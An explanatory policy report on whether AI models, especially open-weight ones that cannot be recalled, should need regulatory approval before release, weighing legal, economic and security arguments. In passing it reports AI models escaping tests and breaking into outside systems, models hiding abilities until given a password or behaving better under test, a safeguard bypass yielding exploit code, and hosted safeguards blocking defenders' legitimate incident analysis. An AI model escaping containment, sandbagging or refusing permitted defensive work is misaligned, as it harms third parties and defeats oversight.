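# Testing before release when a product cannot be recalled

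## What approval before release is, and when a release cannot be undone

Most products go on sale without anyone's permission. For some, mainly medicines, certain medical devices, food additives and pesticides, the law requires the maker to test the product first, give the results to a regulator and wait for a decision. Economists and lawyers call this approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define it by the regulator's power both to require tests and to refuse a release based on the results.

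Approval regulation developed mostly around products that a maker can recall if someone finds a fault the tests missed. But a gene therapy stays in the patient's cells, and an AI model stays on the computer of everyone who has downloaded it. For products like these, the tests before release have to catch faults that later checks would normally help to catch. How much testing the law should demand in such cases is an old problem for drugs and chemicals, but a new one for software that people can copy without limit and alter as they please.

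### Approval, notification, self-certification and liability

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the best-known approval scheme, along with several looser schemes that people confuse with it. In premarket approval, the FDA's own experts review a product's safety and effectiveness before the agency permits its sale, but not all the products it regulates go through this review (FDA, 2017). According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2017), new drugs, biologics and some devices need FDA approval before sale, but dietary supplements do not, and neither do cosmetics, apart from certain color additives.

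A company that puts a new ingredient into a supplement must notify the FDA, which may object, but the company does not need the agency's approval. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, was similar. As Carpenter and Ezell note, it required developers of certain models to report test results to the government but did not tie those results to any approval.

Under self-certification, the maker judges its own product against a standard. In food law, for example, a manufacturer may conclude that experts generally recognize its ingredient as safe, and telling the FDA is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act also relies heavily on self-certification. It requires a check against set standards before a high-risk system goes into use, and in most cases the provider carries out the check itself.

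Liability applies only after harm. Anyone may sell a product, but a maker whose product injures someone may have to pay for the damage. This gives makers a reason to be careful, though a weak one if the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

These arrangements often apply to the same product. A drug company, for example, needs approval, must report side effects afterwards and can still face lawsuits. Approval differs from the other arrangements because it keeps a product of uncertain safety off the market until the regulator is satisfied, whereas the others let it reach the public unless someone acts to stop it.

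### How a missed fault normally gets corrected

No test before release finds everything, and drug regulators do not expect it to. Suppose a new drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and the company has tried it on 3,000 people. The chance that the trials include no cases is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74 percent. The regulator will probably approve the drug in good faith. If 200,000 patients then take it, about 20 will suffer liver failure, and the regulator can see the pattern from doctors' reports. It can then change the label, restrict the drug to certain patients or remove it from sale. The mistaken approval will have seriously harmed about 20 people, but the regulator can stop the drug from harming more.

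Testing has to catch the common faults, surveillance has to catch the rare ones, and recall has to end the harm once a fault is found. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) models this sequence mathematically and compares liability, withdrawal and authorization as ways of governing it. In the first phase, a firm pays for experiments and decides whether to release the product. In the second, the product is in use, learning continues, and the product is withdrawn once enough bad news has come in. The paper concludes that authorization, where a regulator uses it, should be lenient. This advice may not carry over to a product that cannot be withdrawn in the second phase.

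*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) presents a two-period model in which further information about an activity's harm to others arrives only after the activity has started, when undoing it is costly. The paper applies the model to company mergers, where a regulator that changes its mind has to break up a business that has already combined. An irreversible release is the extreme case, because no amount of money can undo it. Surveillance cannot then correct the original decision, but it can still tell people what to protect themselves against and inform the decision about the next product.

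### Three ways in which correction fails

Sometimes a company can retrieve a product but not undo its effects. In November 1961 the German firm Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide, a sedative that many women had taken for morning sickness. The withdrawal spared later pregnancies, but the drug had already malformed the limbs of thousands of children in the womb.

In other cases the product persists or reproduces by itself. Australian sugar researchers released cane toads in Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles damaging the crop. The toads bred, spread across northern Australia and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them. Because the toads were breeding in the wild, a ban on further releases would not have stopped the spread.

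The remaining possibility is that people copy the product and modify it. In early 2023, Meta began sharing an AI model called LLaMA with approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted the files for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating, and people were soon training altered versions.

A single product can fail in more than one of these ways, but copying by people creates a problem that toads do not. A toad's descendants are still toads, so a biologist who studied the species in 1934 would have studied the right animal. Someone who copies a model can deliberately remove the features that made it pass its tests, so the public may live with a different product from the one the regulator examined.

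### Weights, and who holds them

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes them as the billions of numbers that allow anyone with enough computing power to run their own copy. The developer first gives the model general training on huge amounts of data. In post-training, the model then learns to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, among other things. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further. This is called fine-tuning, and it changes the weights, and therefore the model's behavior, usually for a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training.

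A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet without receiving its weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Intermediate arrangements exist, but Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the critical boundary at public download. Until the weights are public, a developer can update filters, revoke a user's access, watch for misuse or shut the whole system down, but it can do none of these things to downloaded copies.

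The boundary also matters for safeguards, because many of them are not in the weights. Providers of hosted models run classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Someone running a downloaded copy can leave the classifiers out. Trained refusals are in the weights, but as Zhang points out, a malicious user can secretly remove them by fine-tuning.

Hosting does not make a release fully reversible. If a criminal has used a hosted model to find a flaw in a bank's software, the criminal will still know about the flaw after the model is switched off. A rival may also have collected enough of the model's answers to train an imitation, known as distillation. The provider can still stop further use, and the US government tested that ability in June 2026.

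### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. According to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026), Fable 5 passed certain requests, including ones about cybersecurity and biology, to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations that would use it to defend software.

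No American law required approval for either, and no regulator had a formal veto. A week before the launch, President Trump signed an executive order allowing the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but participation was voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards.

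Then researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, which used export control law to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. By the company's account, Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a programmer's blog post, reports running a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The script got an error at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes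 after the letter arrived.

Rozenshtein gives both sides' accounts of whether the order was justified. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. That claim is specific enough for others to check, though it comes from the company with the most to lose. The government's letter contained no technical argument that would counter it.

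The legal basis was also uncertain. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating an answer sent over the internet as a release of the technology is a considerable stretch, because a user of a hosted model never sees its weights or source code.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing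 the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic had made promises in exchange. It would hunt for security risks and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and help to write standards for later models. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

The episode worked like a product recall. An outsider reported a fault, the authorities ordered the product off the market, the maker repaired it, the authorities checked the repair, and sales resumed, all within three weeks. It was not approval regulation, since the government stepped in after release and without a settled procedure. Anthropic objected on that ground, but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a proper statute.

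### The same events with public weights

If Anthropic had posted the weights of Fable 5 for download on 9 June, Amazon's researchers could still have found and reported the bypass. The bypass would have mattered less, though, because an attacker with the weights has more direct methods than prompting.

The order of 12 June would probably have had no legal basis. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, part of the US export regulations, unclassified software or technology falls outside the controls once someone has made it available to the public without restriction, including by posting it on the internet. There are narrow exceptions for encryption and files for making firearms. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped export licensing because, in practice, nobody can contain their distribution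 after release. Congress could rewrite the regulation, but that would not recall files already distributed.

The shutdown would have been only partial. Anthropic could have stopped new users by closing its own service and deleting the download page, but the copies downloaded over three days would have kept running. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also share one underlying model, so if Fable 5 had been published, anyone able to remove its safeguards would have come close to having Mythos 5.

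The government also could not have restored access to trusted partners first, because nobody would have lost access. Anthropic could have published its new classifier, and careful companies might have installed it, but the people it was meant to stop would not have. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to study attacks, and it would have had no such data from private copies. Promises about future models would still have been possible, and defenders could still have worked to repair the software that the model could attack.

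If the model's weights had been public, it could not have been recalled, whether or not the recall was justified. If Anthropic's account of the bypass is right, its users would not have lost access for nearly three weeks to a tool that was no more dangerous, in this respect, than others already on the market. If Sacks's account is right, a weapon would have stayed in circulation permanently. By late 2026 the comparison was no longer hypothetical, because GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had hacking abilities close to those of a model that an American developer had withheld.

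Supporters of approval argue that a developer should have to satisfy a regulator with the power to refuse before making a release that nobody can reverse. Opponents argue that approval would do more harm than it prevents, by reducing research, competition and defensive use, and that the law should deal with misuse itself. A third group wants developers to widen access in steps, with checks between them and the strictest threshold before the weights become public.

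## The case for requiring approval before an irreversible release

Supporters of approval point out that nobody can recall published weights, so any protection that depends on controlling the model has to come before release. Someone then has to judge whether the tests are good enough. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for AI approval, argues against leaving that decision to the developer, even though the developer knows the model best, because large-scale harm from AI would fall on the whole population while the developer keeps most of the rewards of success. Competition further weakens the incentive to test thoroughly, because a company that tests for longer may launch second. The plan cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to speed through tests to meet a launch date.

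Suppose a release would earn the developer $1 billion and be worth another $1 billion to users, but has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected damage is $4 billion, twice the total benefit. But if the company is worth $10 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $200 million and the release looks profitable. If a recall could stop the harm after the first 5 percent, the damage would be $10 billion and the expected damage $200 million, and the company could pay for all of it. Liability alone might then be enough to make the company careful.

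A duty to report test results would not solve the problem, because a government that learns of a danger still needs the power to stop the release. For most products, the power to order a recall is enough. *Certified Safe* points out that a regulator with this power also controls releases in practice, since it can reverse any launch. Public model weights cannot be recalled, so a regulator can control their release only by refusing it in advance.

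This reasoning is much stronger for public weights than for hosted models, which the provider can switch off, but most of the proposals cover both. *Certified Safe* would even require approval before training begins, partly because stolen weights cannot be recalled either.

### What the proposals would require

Requiring approval before release had some support within the AI industry. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the company supported licensing and risk assessments before deployment. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with 20 experts and uses the FDA's regulation of the riskiest medical devices as its model. *Certified Safe* instead follows the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for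 AI* (Belfield, 2024; posted online in 2025) describes "release gate regulation" as the last of four stages in national AI regulation.

In 2026 the US government set up a voluntary review of the most capable models, but it reportedly exempted open-weight models made by American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The government had still not published the rules by October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The most recent proposal is MacCarthy's (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, to remove the exemption and make the review mandatory.

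| Proposal | Who decides | At what point | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | A regulator, which could be new or existing | Before a model goes on the market, and again before some high-risk uses | The developer's own evidence, outside audits and possibly trials in real-world conditions |
| *Certified Safe* | A federal agency, through a board of officials and independent experts | Before training and again before deployment | Experiments agreed in advance, some of which the agency repeats |
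| Belfield | National regulators | Before deployment, and eventually before training too | Tests by independent bodies, such as government AI safety institutes |
| MacCarthy | The US government, eventually under an act of Congress | Before deployment, with further checks afterwards | The same risk assessment for open and closed models |

*Certified Safe* goes into the most detail. A developer would enter the process if it planned to train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a rough measure of the model's likely ability. Before training, it would have to predict the model's abilities at various stages and show that its data centers were secure. During training, the agency would write a list of requirements, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The agency would then have full access to the finished model, including its weights, and repeat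 a sample of the experiments without telling the developer which ones. Approval would cover only a specified form of release, so a developer approved only to host a model could not publish it.

The plan acknowledges several problems that it rates as "deep," including writing a complete list of requirements and proving that a model meets them. The training threshold would also go out of date. In 2024 it cost more than $150 million to train a model with the abilities that the threshold implied. The plan cites a projection that this cost would fall to $1 million by 2028 and below $100,000 before 2030. If the agency kept the threshold, it would have to supervise anyone with a few chips, but if it raised the threshold, dangerous models could escape review.

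MacCarthy makes a simpler case for including open models. During a cybersecurity test, an outside testing company's configuration mistake let Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model made by Meta, get onto the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to excuse that version from testing for this reason alone. If testing mistakes are tolerable because a product can be recalled, the American exemption is backwards, since it leaves the releases that a company cannot undo out of a review that covers the ones it can.

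### What drug approval takes for granted

Most of these proposals borrow from regulators that have had decades to develop their methods. Carpenter and Ezell ask what conditions drug approval needs to work, and whether those conditions hold for AI. They take no position on whether approval is the best policy, even for drugs.

Drug approval needs an identifiable product. Patients in a trial and customers at a pharmacy take the same molecule, so researchers can combine data from thousands of people. The regulator also has to know who is developing drugs and when they test them. Patents give companies a reason to declare their discoveries, and companies must register a drug with the FDA before testing it on people in the United States. Selling an unapproved drug is hard to hide, partly because insurers generally pay only for recognized products. Drug companies are few enough for a regulator to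 watch, and doctors control much of how drugs are used after approval.

Approval also depends on knowing how to measure the possible harms. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have established tests and statistics for liver damage. Trials are often large enough to show roughly how likely such harms are. A drug can always have unexpected effects, but regulators usually know which harms to test for.

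AI fits the first of these assumptions poorly. Fine-tuning can change a model's abilities, and so can scaffolding, the software people build around it to help it carry out tasks. A regulator would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new product and whether an accident with one version is evidence about another. Also, a failed drug can sit on a shelf without doing much harm, but someone may steal an unreleased model and use it.

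The leading AI developers were easy to identify when Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024, and the huge cost of training could keep their number small. But cheaper methods could bring in many small organizations that lack the staff for extensive testing. Companies also often deploy models that others made, and may know too little about them to test them properly. These companies are especially hard to supervise when a model's weights are public.

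Measuring harm is the most serious difficulty. Carpenter and Ezell draw on the economist Frank Knight, who described situations in which people can list what might happen but cannot say how likely it is. With AI, they add, even the list may be incomplete. Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, tend to try things that somebody has already imagined. Financial regulators' stress tests before the 2008 crisis likewise did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Advanced models may also behave better in tests than in use.

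A drug trial can estimate the chance that a pill will damage a patient's liver. Tests of a model can show that it is capable of an attack on a hospital, but not how likely someone is to use it for one after it is published, because that depends on who downloads it and what they want. The regulator would have to judge that likelihood with little past data.

Enforcement would also be difficult. A government may be able to detect large training runs because they need so much computing power, but foreign developers may be out of its reach. Drug companies do not always complete the studies they promise, either. A study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research after five years.

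Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, but could develop. American drug law began in 1906 with the power to inspect and remove products, and lawmakers added review before sale only in the 1930s. AI regulators might similarly start with lighter rules, such as reporting requirements, and learn from them. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms could occur while regulators are still learning, and be hard to escape. This is a serious weakness of gradual learning when releases are irreversible, because harmful products released early would stay in circulation.

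*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Carpenter (2024), suggests that AI regulations may be easier to reverse than regulations in other fields. If so, there is a case for starting with a strict rule on the public release of model weights and relaxing it later. A government can repeal a rule that turns out to be too strict, although it cannot give back the benefits people missed in the meantime.

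### How a veto changes research before anyone applies

A regulator's veto can have large effects even if it is rarely used. Carpenter and Ezell explain that in drug approval, most of the cost comes from the experiments before the decision. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would gather on its own, so the company runs more tests and follows the regulator's methods more closely. The company also has reason to earn the regulator's trust, because that improves its chance of quick approval for future drugs, and new drugs tend to earn more than old ones, partly because of patents.

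*Certified Safe* predicts something similar in AI, because developers overtake one another so quickly that a company in trouble with the regulator would soon fall behind. Its approval step before training would also reward developers for accurately forecasting a model's abilities. A developer that overestimated them would have to pay for unnecessary security, while one that underestimated them might have to pause training.

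Requiring approval before release could change how developers build open-weight models. A company that knows the regulator's testers will try to remove its safeguards has a reason to keep dangerous material out of the training data from the beginning, or to invest in safeguards that are hard to remove. Without the rule, it might just train the model shortly before launch to refuse dangerous requests.

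Companies may also learn to pass the tests without making the product safer. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Researchers have shown that an AI model can similarly hide some of its abilities until someone enters a password. Concern about future approvals does not always keep a company honest. Boeing concealed knowledge of unsafe systems while the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX, and *Certified Safe* suggests that aircraft makers may have less to fear because they need new approvals less often. A developer planning to publish one model and then leave the business would have even less reason to protect its reputation.

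### When the approved model is not the one people use

The hardest objection is that the public would soon be using modified versions of the model the regulator approved, since people can sometimes remove an open model's safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, but MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked.

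MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. This is true but does not fully answer the objection, because only the provider of a closed model can cut off a user who tries to remove them.

MacCarthy also wants a ban on models that fail the review. Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face, and cloud companies that run models would have to refuse the banned ones. Some criminals would still get copies, but most companies would avoid them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A ban could make a regulator's refusal to approve a model more effective, but it would not help if the regulator had approved a model that later became dangerous.

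A better answer is to test the modified versions as well. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require developers to document the changes they plan or can foresee. *Certified Safe* proposes that testers use the methods users will have after release, which for open models could include fine-tuning. Approving an open-weight model would then mean approving whatever people could readily turn it into. Ordinary trained refusals would count for little, because testers would remove them before checking what the model could do.

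Testing before approval can't cover techniques that people invent afterward. *Certified Safe* cites chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. When researchers introduced the technique, it immediately improved all sufficiently capable models, including ones already in use. The plan calls for retesting models after release with the latest methods, and the agency could suspend approval if the results were bad. Suspension could end the danger from a hosted model, but not from existing copies of an open one.

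A regulator would therefore have to leave a margin for improvements that nobody has yet made. *Certified Safe* asks for a "safety buffer" of this kind during training, so that precautions are still adequate if a model is somewhat more capable than its developer expects. The same idea could apply to the decision to publish weights. If the buffer is too small, the regulator will approve models that later become dangerous, and if it is too large, it will block models that would have done no serious harm.

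## The case against requiring approval for AI models

Before President Trump's executive order of June 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering a rule that advanced models must be "proven safe" before release, as drugs must. Castro argued in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that the worries behind the rule were legitimate but the rule was a wrong idea. The White House soon appeared to back away from the rule.

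Opponents make several arguments, and answering one may not answer the others. The arguments about general-purpose tools, large firms and politics would apply to any software that needed government permission. The argument that approvals go out of date depends mostly on open weights. The speech argument differs between hosted models and published weights.

### One model, many uses

A drug company seeks approval to sell a drug for a particular condition, so the regulator can compare the benefits and risks for patients who have it. An AI model has no single use, and the same one may help a hospital read scans and a bank detect fraud. The Out of Control newsletter article *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that nobody can say what "proven safe" means for such a product, and that delaying one model could slow progress across the economy. It also cites slow drug approvals as a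 warning, and notes that models often last only 10 to 15 months while a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop. The figure for drugs covers all of their development, not just the regulator's review.

A regulator could test only for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, instead of certifying every use. The evidence on whether tests can reliably find those abilities comes later in this report.

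A regulator that refuses to approve a model because it is too good at hacking also keeps hospitals from using it. The provider of a hosted model can block hacking requests and still serve hospitals, but a developer who publishes the weights has to give everyone the same file. A refusal therefore does more harm when the weights are open, for the same reason that a mistaken approval does.

### Approvals that go out of date

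In the Washington Examiner, independent researcher Burak Oktenli defended exempting open models from the US review (*Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke*, 2026). Once a model is public, people fine-tune it, compress it and connect it to other tools, producing thousands of variants. Oktenli argues that a government test of the original could be obsolete within days yet still give users "a misleading government-approved glow." A hospital might skip its own checks on a variant because the original had passed.

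Oktenli would rather test the systems people run, including their tools, permissions and network access. An AI agent with passwords and a network connection can do damage that a model file in a repository cannot.

False reassurance has a fairly simple remedy. Oktenli wants developers to publish each model's hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. An approval could then apply only to the version with that hash, and the hospital could check whether its copy matched.

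This would not stop deliberate misuse. *Certified Safe* would still address that by having testers modify the model before the regulator decides. Whether the testers can anticipate what others will do to the model is another question for the later evidence. Oktenli's alternative does not fully address misuse either, because regulators can inspect a hospital's system but not one that a criminal runs in private.

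### Who can afford to apply

Out of Control argues that "paperwork favors the powerful." Suppose an application costs $5 million and delays a launch by three months. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would hardly notice the fee, but a startup with $20 million in the bank would lose a quarter of its money and still have to pay its staff while it waited. Large firms would also apply more often, giving them more chances to earn the regulator's trust. Castro expects AI companies to compete less on technical merit and more on their standing with regulators.

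Supporters can respond by proposing a size threshold. The one in *Certified Safe* would exempt most startups and universities, at least until training becomes much cheaper. But many small groups modify open models instead of training their own, and they would bear much of the burden if every modified version needed approval. A single demanding test of the original model that also covered its modified versions would spare these groups most of that burden, but they would lose the model entirely if the regulator refused to approve it.

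The behavior of large companies does not show who would gain from required approval. OpenAI supported licensing in 2023, as this argument would predict, but it later signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against "premature restrictions on open models." Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signers, including Amazon and Nvidia. Some of these companies sell the chips or computing power needed to run open models, so they have their own reasons to want more such models.

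### Permission and politics

Castro argues that technical decisions inevitably become political once a release needs the government's permission. Castro says Anthropic's recent dispute with the US Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all the company's commercial models. Even the narrow rule that former national security officials must submit their books for review has led to years of disputes.

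The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, shares this fear but gives the best reply to it. The government suspended Fable 5 without any approval law, and Cato complains that nobody outside knew what standard the model had failed or what would make it safe enough. Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Cato still opposes FDA-style approval, but it calls the present arrangement "somehow worse than a formal licensing process" and concedes that a process set up by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow appeals.

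So officials can interfere for political reasons even without an approval law. A law could still make this worse by giving them a routine chance to obstruct every release, whereas export controls were improvised. Published criteria and deadlines would limit such obstruction but not eliminate it. Political pressure would also last longer for hosted models, because an official could threaten to suspend an approval at any time. That threat loses most of its force once a model's weights are public.

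### Publishing a model as speech

The speech argument assumes that releasing a model is more like publishing a book than selling a pill. It is based on American law, which is especially strict about prior restraints, rules or orders that stop people from publishing something instead of penalizing them afterwards. Courts presume that a prior restraint violates the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech. A licensing rule can count as a prior restraint even if officials grant most licenses, because people may censor themselves to please the licensor.

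Opponents often cite the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it, the department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license to "export" it. Under the rules a court later reviewed, posting such a program on the internet could count as exporting it, and officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer the application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the licensing decision.

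In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write and read, to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court then applied three safeguards from the Supreme Court's decision in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a film censorship case: a short and fixed time limit, prompt court review, and a duty on the censor to go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules failed the first two, and the judges did not decide whether the third applied.

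The ruling did not forbid all licensing of code, and the judges gave no opinion on object code, the version a computer runs. The decision also has no binding force. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew it to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. In 2003 a judge ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

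Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment does not generally protect distributing weights, because even a skilled engineer cannot understand billions of numbers by reading them. Researchers do learn from studying weights, but Rozenshtein responds with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also treat sharing weights as conduct.

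A stronger version of the argument relies on what models produce. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information from any source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, but points out that most people use hosted models. The courts have not resolved the issue. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to call a model's output speech, and the case then settled.

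A ruling on gun designs has since weakened the slogan that code is speech. New Jersey had made it a crime to give files for 3D-printing firearms to unlicensed people in the state. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. Judges must look at what the code does, what it conveys, and who is communicating with whom. Weights that people download to run would probably have a weak claim to protection under that test, though weights shared among researchers might have a stronger one. Defense Distributed, which publishes the gun files, has asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Defense Distributed, 2026), and in September the Court told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

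An approval requirement might be lawful even if publishing weights counts as speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025), who favor restricting dangerous models, think that courts would probably not protect weights but advise lawmakers to assume that they will. An approval rule could then survive a legal challenge if it set clear standards, required prompt decisions, allowed court review and made the government justify each refusal. If the rule depended on the content of a model's output, such as instructions for a biological weapon, it would also have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Mark and Scher expect that preventing such weapons would qualify. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack on the United States was imminent.

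A drug company has to show that its drug is safe and effective, so the FDA can refuse approval if the evidence is inconclusive. Under the safeguards Mark and Scher describe, the government would have to quickly show why a model should not be released. Inconclusive tests might then lead to a release that nobody could reverse. The speech argument may therefore do more to weaken an approval rule than to prevent one.

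### Voluntary testing and liability

Opponents generally still want models to be tested. Castro would give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models in cooperation with their developers. Most leading developers already take part. This voluntary approach gives the government access to models without a veto over their release, but a reckless developer can decline to take part.

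For harm that does occur, Castro looks to the rules for publishers, who need no permission to publish but may be liable for fraud or defamation. Coleman (2026), in slides for a Kentucky legislative committee, recommends relying on existing law, including consumer protection and civil rights law, instead of special rules for AI. Liability is attractive because no official has to predict the harm. The First Amendment would not necessarily bar it, since the Third Circuit remarked that the amendment does not absolutely protect manufacturers whose products cause damage because of defective code.

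Liability works less well for open-weight models. Suppose a criminal downloads a model, removes its refusals and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital would have to find out which model the criminal used, then persuade a court that publishing it was careless and that the developer shares responsibility for the damage. A hosting provider's records might help, but a developer has no records of what people do with private copies. Prosecuting the criminal might deter others but would not take the model away from them.

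A legislature could strengthen liability by holding developers responsible for foreseeable modifications to their models and requiring them to carry insurance. Insurers would then probably want to see test results before covering a release, which would be a form of private approval.

### Access for defenders and researchers

The companies that signed the Microsoft letter argue that open weights let organizations build on an advanced model without training their own, use cheaper models for easier tasks, keep their data in-house, and avoid depending on one supplier. They also say that open weights allow more developers to compete and let outside researchers look for faults that the developer of a closed model might miss or hide. They admit that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, but argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway and that defenders need models of comparable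 ability.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site that distributes models. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to analyze the attack, which involved more than 17,000 actions according to SC Media. They first tried hosted models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the safeguards blocked many of their requests for containing real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left the company.

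This case is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct defenders, and the attackers were not open models. It is weaker evidence for publishing every model. Providers could give vetted defenders less restricted versions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, although a company under attack may not have time to apply. Some defenders could also receive weights privately, which would protect their data without making the model public.

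The comparison with open-source software is also limited, because people who want to misuse an open model have no reason to install a fix for its safeguards, whereas the owners of a web server want its flaws repaired. Outside scrutiny of an open model can still help defenders prepare and help developers improve the next model. Whether these benefits outweigh the help to attackers depends on how much the release adds to the tools they already have and whether any safeguards survive modification.

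## The case for release in steps, with stricter thresholds for open models

The third position falls between requiring a license for every advanced model and leaving every developer free to choose. Its supporters would allow most open releases but set a risk threshold above which developers could not release a model's weights straight to the public. The threshold would be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer of an open model gives up control at release. A model above the threshold could still reach some users in steps, for example through a hosted service or downloads for vetted researchers. Meanwhile, the developer would look for problems, and defenders would repair the software that the model could attack.

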